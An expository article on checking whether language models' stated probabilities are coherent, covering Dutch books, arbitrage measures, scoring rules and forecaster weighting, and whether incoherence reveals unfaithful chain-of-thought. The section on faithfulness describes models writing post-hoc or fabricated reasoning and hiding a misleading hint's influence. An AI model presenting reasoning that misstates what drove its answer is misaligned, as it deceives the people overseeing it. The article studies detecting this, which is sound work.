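# Using coherence checks on stated probabilities to detect unfaithful model reasoning

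## Stated probabilities, coherence and unfaithful reasoning

People now ask large language models, which are programs that continue text, for forecasts such as how likely a candidate is to win or a drug to pass its trial. The model usually writes a few paragraphs of argument and then gives a number between 0 and 1, called a *stated probability*. A coherence check tests whether these numbers are consistent with each other. The tester asks the model *linked questions*, whose answers constrain each other by logic or probability theory, and looks for answers that violate those constraints. Nobody has to wait for the outcome, so the checks take little effort and work even on questions that no one can grade yet. A more ambitious use would be to detect written reasoning that had little to do with the model's answer.

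Suppose we ask a model whether the central bank will cut its main interest rate by the end of March. The model writes about falling inflation and weak hiring, then gives a probability of 0.7. In a new session, where the model has no memory of the first, we ask whether the bank will reach the end of March without a cut. The model writes about the governors' cautious speeches and the danger of cutting too early, then gives a probability of 0.5. Each argument is plausible on its own.

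Something has certainly gone wrong. Exactly one of the two things will happen, so the probabilities must sum to 1, and these sum to 1.2. If the 0.7 stands, the other answer should have been 0.3. The gap of 0.2 between the number the model stated and the number its other answer implies is the *residual*. The check cannot tell which answer is off, and both may be. (Someone who bought bets at both prices would lose money whatever the bank did; such a set of bets is a Dutch book.)

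In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for written probabilities on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Its answers were incoherent in at least 57 pairs, with both probabilities above one half in 47 and both below in 10. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode and asked only for numbers, so the model gave no argument that could be compared with its probabilities to test for unfaithfulness.

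In the bank case, we don't yet know whether either argument produced its number. Weighing inflation and hiring may have led the model to 0.7, and dwelling on the speeches may have led it to 0.5. Both arguments would then be faithful, even though the two wordings led to incompatible probabilities. Alternatively, the model may have settled on each number as soon as it read the question, then written the argument to fit. The probabilities sum to 1.2 in either case, so the sum alone can't show which happened.

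### Where the number comes from

There are several ways to get a probability from a model, and they measure different things. The simplest is to ask the model to write one, which gives a stated probability. The stated probability matters most for studying reasoning because it is the conclusion of the model's written argument.

A second way to get a probability from a model is to calculate it from the model's next-token probabilities instead of reading the number it writes. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a model whether a proposed answer was true and divided the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors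 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar method for decimals. It assigns each of the ten digits that could follow "0." the midpoint of its range, such as 0.75 for 7, and averages these midpoints, weighted by the digits' probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6, 6 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1, the result is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.73, whichever digit the model goes on to write.

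Sampling gives another measure of confidence. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Matta and colleagues ran each question 16 times and used the share of runs that agreed on an answer as the confidence in it. One can also average the confidence numbers the model writes across the runs. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) considers these signals alongside the hedging words in the model's answer, which the researchers map onto numbers.

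Each method relies on an assumption. A probability that the model writes down is only as reliable as the model's access to its own uncertainty. The share of samples that give an answer reflects randomness in how the program picks words, and Matta and colleagues point out that treating this share as the model's uncertainty about the world is an assumption.

Probabilities read from a model's answer tokens can differ greatly from the ones it writes out. When Li and colleagues read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities from the first token of its answer, pairs that should have summed to 1 missed by 0.293 on average, mostly by falling short. With written probabilities, the same pairs missed by 0.122 and tended to overshoot. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept a set of answers fixed across five open models and four question sets, and changed only the text before them. The average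 token-based score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and its probability. A tester should therefore not mix readouts within one check. Matta and colleagues also point out that a check assumes both that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the readout reports them, so a failure shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one.

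### The rules

Few rules are needed. In the standard axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. With the usual definition of conditional probability, that yields everything the checks use:

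- The complement rule: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). When several outcomes exclude each other and one of them must happen, their probabilities sum to 1.
- Monotonicity: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A cut by March is also a cut by June, so June cannot get the lower number.
- Conditional probability: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is above zero. A model with 0.7 on a cut, and 0.4 on a stock market rally given a cut, has to put 0.28 on getting both.

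A set of probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. For example, suppose exactly one of three parties will win an election, and a model gives each party a probability of 0.4. Any one or two of these probabilities are coherent, but all three together are not, because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

This is why a model can do well on one rule and badly on another. In Li and colleagues' tests, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed the complement rule by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, summed to 1.14 rather than 1. Part of any such miss is chance, since Jev gave slightly different numbers when the researchers repeated an identical request. They estimated that a perfectly coherent system with the same variation would have missed the complement rule by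 0.013, which is the *noise floor*. Jev's average miss on that rule was about five times as large.

### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

Stated probabilities can be coherent and still have no connection to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who assigns probability 1 to "this sentence ruling the universe". If that forecaster assigns 0 to the negation and keeps all other probabilities consistent with these, the forecasts will pass every coherence check. The same article compares coherence to consistency among ordinary beliefs, which can be consistent even if all of them are false. Li and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a system answers 1/3 whenever they ask whether one of three labels applies and 2/3 whenever they ask whether it does not. The system satisfies every rule in their battery but gives no information about the particular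 case.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time. Matta and colleagues show that good calibration can tell us little. Suppose a model gets 60% of a test right and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time. Its calibration error on that test is zero, but its stated confidence doesn't distinguish answers it can reliably get right from lucky guesses. The model is also incoherent, because it would give 0.6 to each of three mutually exclusive answers to one question, for a total probability above 1.

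The two properties are related. Suppose a tester collects many pairs like the one about the central bank, each an event and its negation. Exactly half of the events in the pool will happen, because one event in each pair must. If the stated probabilities in each pair sum to 1.2 on average, the average stated probability is 0.6, so the tester knows it is 0.1 too high before learning any outcomes. Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their three labels. The probabilities stated for the label questions should have averaged 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380, so the researchers could identify a bias in that form of question without looking at the correct answers.

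*Accuracy* is how close the answers came to what happened. A common measure for a single forecast is its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the bank cuts, the incoherent pair scores 0.09 for the 0.7 and 0.25 for the 0.5. A model that gave the coherent answers 0.1 and 0.9 would score 0.81 on each, so the incoherent model would be more useful to anyone planning around the bank's decision.

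### Faithful reasoning and its failures

Nothing so far has addressed the paragraphs about inflation and speeches. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is called its *chain of thought*, and the property one hopes it has is usually called faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. According to Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, there is still no consensus on how to define faithfulness precisely. From here on, *faithful reasoning* means written reasoning that reports what determined the answer.

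Reasoning can be unfaithful in more than one way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term *post-hoc reasoning* for cases where the model's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning. In the example, the model would have its 0.7 on reading the question and would write the inflation paragraph afterwards to support it. *Fabricated reasoning* cites facts, numbers or steps that the model invented or did not use. The paragraph might mention a survey of economists that nobody conducted, or the average of five scenarios that the model never worked through. For example, when Cox and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity toward the wrong answer to a sports question, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

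These two overlap, since an argument composed to support a settled answer usually presents its steps as the ones that led there, but they don't always occur together. A model may settle on 0.7 because of inflation and then write a paragraph that correctly names inflation as the reason. In the terms of *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024), such an explanation can be faithful in the "explanatory" sense, because it reflects how the model decided, without being faithful in the "causal" sense, which also requires the answer to depend on the text the model wrote. Conversely, a model can make up a survey in which 70% of economists expect a cut and then answer 0.7 because of it. The paragraph is then a true account of where the number came from, even though the survey is fabricated.

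The remaining case is the *omitted influence*, where something influenced the answer but the reasoning leaves it out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a model that changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, while its chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. Every sentence in such a chain of thought may be true, and the model may even have used some of them. That paper counts the omission as a failure of completeness, while *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception in language models, classifies very similar findings as fabrication, because the model offers an elaborate justification in place of the real cause. Both classifications seem partly right, because a model that leaves out the real cause tends to put something else in its place.

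In the central bank example, if the two answers were not incompatible by chance, the cause was probably the difference in wording between "will cut" and "without a cut". Neither argument mentions this difference, so the incoherent probabilities are some evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The evidence is weak, because the wording could also have led the model to different considerations, which it then wrote down and really used.

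For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label the faithfulness of more than a thousand chains of thought from four models. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a correct answer to be unfaithful (about 23%), compared with 204 of the 393 that ended in a wrong one (52%). Accuracy is therefore some guide to faithfulness, but far from a conclusive one. The connection may also be weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning path, so the annotators relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. These signs will appear more often in bad reasoning whether or not that reasoning produced the answer.

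### A relation among outputs and a claim about causes

Coherence is a relation among a model's outputs, so anyone can check it from the stated probabilities alone, without the reasoning between them. Faithfulness is a causal claim that the answer came from what the reasoning reports. Jia and colleagues represent it as a path from prompt to reasoning to answer, with three requirements. The reasoning must contain enough to determine the answer, it must capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer, and the answer must actually depend on the reasoning. They note that the last requirement "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Testing it requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

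A model might write a correct chain of reasoning without using every step. Wang and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic modulo 97, where −1 becomes 96, using chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. One model might compute 96 from the middle step, while another might ignore that step and compute 96 directly from the original expression. Both write the same correct chain when no step has been altered, so only altering the middle step would show which model uses it.

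Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests researchers call faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, because they edit a model's input and compare its outputs. They regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate inner workings and still have them agree. They add that a model could give contradictory answers while using the same parameters for both, so a contradiction doesn't prove that the workings are separate either. Siegel and colleagues are less sceptical and treat edits to the input as a way to measure explanatory faithfulness. *Position* (2026) describes faithfulness tests as one kind of self-consistency that developers could train for. In its version, a tester changes the factors in the prompt that are described as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the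 model behaves as that reasoning implied.

That kind of test at least involves the reasoning. A check on probabilities compares 0.7 with 0.5 and would give the same result if the model had written nothing at all. If it is evidence about faithfulness, it can only be indirect evidence, of the sort that a fever is about an infection, and its strength depends on two rates: how often answers fail the check when the reasoning behind them was unfaithful, and how often they fail when it was faithful. By Bayes's theorem,

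odds of unfaithful reasoning after a failed check = odds before × P(fail given unfaithful) / P(fail given faithful).

For a passed check, P(pass) replaces P(fail) in both places. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of unfaithful cases and 40% of faithful ones fail the check. Shen and colleagues' experts judged about a third of their chains unfaithful. With that starting point, a failed check raises the probability of unfaithful reasoning from 33% to 42%, and a passed one lowers it to 25%. If the two rates were equal, neither result would change the probability. To know how much a failed or passed coherence check should change one's belief that the reasoning was unfaithful, we need to find out how far apart the two rates are.

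## The Dutch book theorem and the measurement of incoherence

To compare how often faithful and unfaithful reasoning fails a coherence check, we need a definition of failure that fits any set of linked questions and a measure of how bad each failure is. The Dutch book theorem, an old result about betting, provides both.

A stated probability can be treated as the fair price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an interest rate cut by the end of March and 0.5 to no cut. A trader sells one contract on each outcome at those prices to a customer who trusts the model's probabilities, and collects 1.10. Exactly one contract pays out, so the trader keeps 0.10 whether or not the bank cuts rates. The buyer and seller of each contract together stake 1 (0.60 and 0.40 for the first), so the trader's sure gain is 0.05 per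 unit staked. If the prices had summed to 0.90, the trader could have gained the same amount by buying both contracts.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned this kind of exploitation only in passing in a 1926 essay, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem in 1937. A finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. This is the definition of coherence from the previous section, so the coherent sets are exactly the ones that are safe from a sure loss.

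One direction is easy to prove. If some distribution fits the prices, every contract costs its expected payoff under that distribution. Each bet therefore has an expected gain of zero, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected gain, so no such combination exists.

For the other direction, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to build a Dutch book from a violation of each axiom. Prices violate additivity, for example, if A and B exclude each other and the price of "A or B" is below the sum of their separate prices. The trader then sells A and B separately and buys "A or B". The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the trader keeps the difference in price. These constructions work only if the model has priced every event in the axiom. Usually it has priced only some of them, and then the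 trader needs a general method.

### Finding the best book

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, set the method out for forecasts of stock returns. It has four steps:

1. List the *atoms*, the finest outcomes that the events jointly distinguish. The bank example has two, a cut and no cut.
2. Build the *incidence matrix* M, with a row for each event and a column for each atom. The entry Mᵢⱼ is 1 if atom j belongs to event i, and 0 otherwise.
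3. Give each event a stake bᵢ, positive for buying the contract and negative for selling it. If atom j occurs, the trader gains Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the stated probability of event i.
4. Find the stakes that make the smallest of these gains as large as possible, while the total stake Σᵢ |bᵢ| stays at or below 1.

The last step is a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints and can be solved quickly with standard software. The maximum is the *arbitrage profit*. Without the cap on the total stake, the trader could keep doubling every bet and the profit would have no limit. In the bank example, the trader does best by selling half a unit of each contract, which gains 0.05 whether or not the bank cuts.

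The same number can also be interpreted without betting. The program protects the trader against the worst atom, which is equivalent to protecting against the worst probability distribution over the atoms, because an average of gains is never lower than the smallest of them. If such a distribution gives event i probability qᵢ, then the q's are coherent by construction, and the trader's expected gain is Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).

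So far the trader picks the stakes and an opponent then picks the worst q. The minimax theorem allows us to reverse the order without changing the result. Once q is fixed, the best use of a total stake of 1 is to put all of it on the event where q and p differ most, which gains exactly that difference. The opponent therefore looks for the coherent q whose largest difference from p is smallest:

arbitrage profit = min over coherent q of max over i of |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

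The profit equals the largest change to any single probability needed to reach the nearest coherent set. For the bank, that set is 0.55 and 0.45, so each probability moves by 0.05. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the result to papers from 2002 and 2015.

Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the method with one especially incoherent set of answers from a model. They divided a stock's next-day return by its recent standard deviation and asked for the probability that the result, z, would fall in various ranges. The model gave 0.4000 for z between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for z between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for z between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum, 0.7833, is 0.0334 too low. The best book buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. If z lands in either narrow range, the trader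 collects a third on that contract and pays out a third on the wide one, and if z lands outside both, no contract pays. Either way, the trader keeps the difference in price, which is 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011.

The correction is the same size. Raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering that of the wide one by the same amount makes both sides equal to about 0.8056. The linear program put no money on the other ranges the model had answered questions about.

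### Other ways to measure a failure

The simplest measure is the residual in one identity, which is 0.10 for the bank and 0.0334 for the stock. It is easy to interpret because the tester knows which rule the answers broke. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) takes this approach, looking for Dutch books in separate tests of whether different descriptions of one event get the same probability, whether larger events get at least the probability of the smaller ones they contain, and whether the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to 1.

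But answers can pass a battery of this kind and still be incoherent. Suppose the model that gave each of three parties a 0.4 chance of winning the election also gives each a 0.6 chance of not winning. Every complement pair sums to 1, but the three chances of winning sum to 1.2. The linear program detects this incoherence and gives a profit of 0.2 / 3, or about 0.067.

Another option is to measure the total correction instead of the largest one. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) gives every stated probability, including conditional ones, an upward and a downward adjustment and finds the smallest total adjustment that restores consistency. A third option is the straight-line distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, with each probability as a coordinate.

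Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, keep the betting but divide the sure gain by what one side puts up. Their *rate of loss* uses the stake of the person with the incoherent prices, and their *rate of profit* uses the stake of the person who exploits them. In the bank example the customer puts up 1.10 and the trader 0.90, so the rate of loss is 0.10 / 1.10 = 0.091 and the rate of profit is 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The best bet can depend on the divisor. For three exclusive outcomes priced at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, one of which must happen, Schervish and colleagues show that the trader gets the best rate of profit, 3/7, by ignoring the third outcome. Equal bets on all three give a larger gain per unit of total stake (0.167 against 0.15).

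The table applies each measure to the bank, to two unrelated pairs with the same stated probabilities as the bank, and to the stock.

| Measure | Bank (0.6, 0.5) | Two such pairs | Stock (0.4000, 0.3833, 0.8167) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual in the broken identity | 0.100 | 0.100 in each | 0.033 |
| Arbitrage profit (largest correction) | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Smallest total correction | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
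| Straight-line distance | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| Rate of loss | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Rate of profit | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.035 |

Adding a second contradiction as large as the first doubles the total correction but does not change the arbitrage profit, because the trader's total stake is fixed and splitting it over both contradictions earns no more than betting on one. Arbitrage profit shrinks as an identity gains terms. A residual of 0.10 yields a profit of 0.05 when spread over two events, but only 0.01 when spread over ten exclusive outcomes. A lower profit on a longer check is therefore not a sign of better coherence.

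All of these measures depend on which events the tester asks about. Answers about unrelated events are always coherent, so a score of zero may mean only that the questions had no constraints between them. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, since the trader can ignore the new contracts. An average of residuals, by contrast, falls when the tester adds easy questions that the model gets right. Schervish and colleagues show that a forecaster who is incoherent because their prices for three outcomes sum to less than 1 can still price a conditional bet with the usual formula, p₂ / (p₂ + p₃), without raising the trader's rate of profit.

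We can also check only a limited number of events together, because each new yes-or-no event can double the number of atoms. Forty unrelated events would need about a trillion columns. Dragonevskiy considers traders who may combine only a few linked claims at a time, such as a claim and its negation, or a conjunction and its parts. Checking against these traders stays manageable as the set grows, while checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Passing the smaller checks rules out only the Dutch books that these traders could make.

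### Incoherent forecasts and accuracy

De Finetti also gave an argument against incoherence that does not involve betting, which matters because a coherence check would be a poor guide to anything if incoherence did harm only in betting. The argument uses a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty for forecasts that people expect to minimise only by stating the probability they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 after stating 0.6 and 0.2425 after stating 0.65. If the penalty were the plain distance, stating 0.65 would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is improper.

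Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No coherent set has such an alternative. In the bank example, the coherent pair 0.55 and 0.45 has a total squared penalty 0.005 lower than the stated pair 0.6 and 0.5, whether or not the bank cuts. The penalties are 0.405 and 0.41 if it cuts, and 0.605 and 0.61 if it doesn't.

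The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome makes every event true or false, so we can write it as a list of ones and zeros and plot it as a point. The coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these points, so they fill a flat-sided shape with outcomes at its corners. An incoherent set lies outside the shape, and moving it to the nearest point of the shape brings it closer to every corner. The squared penalty in an outcome is the squared distance to its corner, so the move lowers the penalty in every outcome by at least the square of the distance moved, here 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a generalised distance that has the same property.

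In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) used a version of this result to defend coherence to people who care about truth rather than money. He listed conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet and argued that, on every such measure, incoherent beliefs are less accurate than some coherent alternative. He later conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* that he had not justified all of these conditions well and that they were stronger than necessary.

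Some coherent set is guaranteed to beat the incoherent one, but most coherent sets don't. The coherent 0.1 and 0.9 from the previous section would still do far worse than 0.6 and 0.5 if the bank cut. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) states that valuing accuracy and valuing coherence are compatible but not equivalent, and that only certain ways of becoming less incoherent guarantee better accuracy. Dragonevskiy shows that partial repairs can also help, since moving the answers to the nearest set that satisfies a chosen group of rules lowers the squared penalty in every outcome, even if other rules remain broken.

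### From probabilities to choices

De Finetti's result is an example of a *representation theorem*, which proves that behaviour obeys certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective or set of beliefs could account for it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that such theorems make good tests for language models because they are exhaustive. If a model's answers pass, no further test of the same answers can show that they are irrational in the relevant sense. Ordinary sets of checks don't provide this guarantee, as the election example showed.

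For choices without uncertainty, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. The tester gives the model a budget and a list of prices, asks what it would buy, and repeats this at other prices. Suppose a model has 10 dollars each time. When tea costs 2 and coffee costs 1, it buys four teas and two coffees. When the prices swap, it buys two teas and four coffees. In each round it could have bought the other bundle for 8 dollars, so its choices imply that it prefers each bundle to the other. Afriat's theorem implies that no sensible preference explains both purchases. A trader can exploit this contradiction by buying each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 dollars and selling it to the model at the prices where the model pays 10, for a total profit of 4 dollars on the model's 20 dollars of spending. This is called a *money pump*, and it is the equivalent of a Dutch book for preferences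 rather than probabilities.

Andrews compares two ways to grade such failures. The first is how far the tester must shrink the budgets used in the comparisons before the contradiction disappears, which is 20% in this example. This measure changes smoothly with the model's choices but can miss a contradiction when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget. The second is to use money pump indices, which catch every contradiction but can jump after a tiny change in what the model buys.

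A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito tests beliefs and preferences together. In this test, the model spends its budget on claims that each pay out in one state of the world. Suppose it buys more rain claims than dry-weather claims when rain claims cost twice as much, and more dry-weather claims when those cost twice as much. If the model doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake, the first purchase makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. No single probability of rain fits both purchases, and the tester can discover this without asking the model for a probability. This is useful for checking reasoning because the probability a model writes down may have little to do with its choices.

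Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a "cautious pensioner" and a "bold investor" should agree. He also stresses that a model could pass every test while having terrible beliefs and goals.

### Objections to the betting argument

Philosophers have argued for decades that a trader's ability to exploit someone's probabilities doesn't show that those probabilities are irrational. The person may simply refuse the bet, because they dislike risk or have what Ramsey called a "reluctance to bother with trifles". Alan Hájek adds that the same prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain if someone generous takes the other side, which he calls a Czech book. So the prospect of losing money can't be what is wrong with incoherence.

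The usual defence, which the Encyclopedia attributes to Ramsey, is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency. Someone with incoherent probabilities evaluates the same prospects differently depending on "the precise form in which the options were offered".

 

For language models, the duality supports a stronger reply. The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, so a tester can use it without referring to bets. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat their profits as measures of incoherence, not financial returns.

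The argument also assumes that people would buy and sell at the same price. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) shows that this usually unstated assumption is crucial for deriving ordinary probabilities. A cautious forecaster might buy a contract on the cut at 0.50 but sell it only at 0.60, and buy a contract on no cut at 0.40 but sell it only at 0.50. No trader can exploit those ranges, because they contain 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1. If a model had to give single numbers and picked the top of each range, it would state 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to 1.1. Some measured incoherence may therefore come from asking for more precision than the model's evidence supports.

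Additivity is another difficulty, because people may accept either of two bets alone but refuse to take both. The Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who has 4 dollars, needs 2 for the bus, and so might risk 2 dollars on either bet but not all 4 on both. Measuring payoffs in utility instead of money helps only if the utilities are additive. The accuracy argument doesn't rely on packages of bets, but adding the penalties for separate events requires a similar assumption.

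The most serious objection is that coherence requires certainty about every logical truth. A person who had never heard of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and gave the theorem a probability of 0.9 would be open to a sure loss, even though that probability seems reasonable. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, one can rule out every Dutch book only by knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) weakens the standard so that only trading strategies a computer can carry out in a reasonable time count against the forecaster. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose keeping the full standard and using rates of incoherence to guide uncertainty about mathematics. The objection has little force against a check on "cut" and "no cut", where the logic is trivial, but more against a large panel whose only contradiction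 involves dozens of answers.

### What a guaranteed profit leaves open

A positive profit, like a residual, doesn't show which of the stated probabilities is wrong. In the stock example, raising the first number to 0.4334 would repair the set, as would raising the second to 0.4167 or lowering the third to 0.7833. The linear program spreads the correction evenly because it minimises the largest change, so the even spread isn't evidence about where the error lies. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* adds that changing a single number isn't always enough to repair the set. Similarly, for bets placed over time, a sure loss doesn't imply that either forecast is inaccurate, according to *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026).

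The trader's profit also doesn't show what caused the incoherence. Dragonevskiy describes a cause that involves no reasoning. Suppose half the writers of the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and each camp tends to write in its own style. If believers wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in the other, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is worded in the first style and 0.4 when it is worded in the second. A trader can profit by buying a bet on the claim at 0.4 and selling it at 0.6, even though both probabilities are accurate predictions of the text.

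## Checks between separate forecasts

People who combine human forecasts used incoherence to weight forecasters years before anyone measured it in language models. A plain average gives a guesser as much weight as an expert, and there is often no record of past accuracy to tell them apart. Coherence can substitute for that record, since checking whether a person's probabilities fit together takes only a few extra linked questions.

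The usual method finds the coherent set of probabilities nearest to each person's stated ones and measures the straight-line distance d between them. It then averages these coherent sets, giving less weight to people with a larger d. A common weight is e^(−βd), where a larger β penalises incoherence more heavily.

Suppose two people estimate the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. Anna answers 0.9, 0.1 and 1, which is coherent, so her weight is 1. Ben answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. His first two numbers should add up to his third, but their sum is 0.3 too high. The nearest coherent set is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, at a distance of 0.173, which gives Ben a weight of 0.18 with β = 10. The average of the corrected numbers for Armstrong is 0.84 with these weights and 0.70 with equal weights.

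Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, combined forecasts from people who were incoherent or skipped some questions, and reported gains in accuracy on real forecasting data. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied a similar method to nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts more accurate than correcting the incoherence alone. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked extra linked questions to check coherence and improved accuracy over the plain average by up to 30%.

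### Why coherent people tend to be right

Psychologists had previously found no consistent correlation between a person's coherence and their accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) blame small samples and mismatched scoring, since the old coherence scores let errors in opposite directions cancel out and the accuracy scores did not. They reanalysed 58 students' answers to questions on 60 topics, such as the moon landing. Weighting the answers by coherence cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting them equally.

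The gain depended on the order of the questions. Some students answered all the questions on one topic in a row, while others answered a question on every other topic before returning to the same one. Weighting worked better when linked questions were far apart, even though that spacing makes it harder to stay coherent. Collins and colleagues explain that correct answers are automatically coherent. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 1 for Armstrong and 0 for Aldrin, even an hour apart, without thinking about probability theory. To make the numbers add up, someone who is guessing has to remember the earlier ones, which is difficult after a long gap.

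Coherence was also specific to the topic. When the researchers weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small for the spaced questions and nearly vanished for the grouped ones. So coherent answers about the moon were mainly a sign of knowing about the moon, and much less a sign of careful reasoning.

In a second dataset, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two fictional species of turtle from statistics the experimenters supplied. Applying Bayes's theorem gave the right answers, so the same skill made people both coherent and accurate. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. With the harshest weighting, though, accuracy got slightly worse as the groups grew from 25 to 100 people. Four participants had answered 0.5 to every question, which earned them high weights because those answers are perfectly coherent, and larger groups were more likely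 to include one of them. Karvetski and colleagues had met a similar problem with people who used 0.5 to mean "I don't know". Their weights worked better without the complement rule, which anyone can satisfy by answering 0.5 twice.

### The first checks on language models

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this approach to AI systems for a different reason, to find mistakes in systems that might outperform any human judge. If the true answers to a set of questions must be related in a certain way, then answers that break that relation include at least one error, whoever gave them. The chess engine Leela, which plays far better than any human, sometimes drastically changed its estimate of a player's winning chances when the researchers rotated the board in positions where rotation makes no difference to the game.

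For forecasting, the researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions with 1,220 variants. These included 175 pairs of a question and its negation and 104 questions with several paraphrases. Another 50 asked for a quantity that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by 2025, 2028 and later years. The last 51 sets asked for P(A), P(B), P(A given B) and P(B given A), which Bayes's theorem relates. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

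| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
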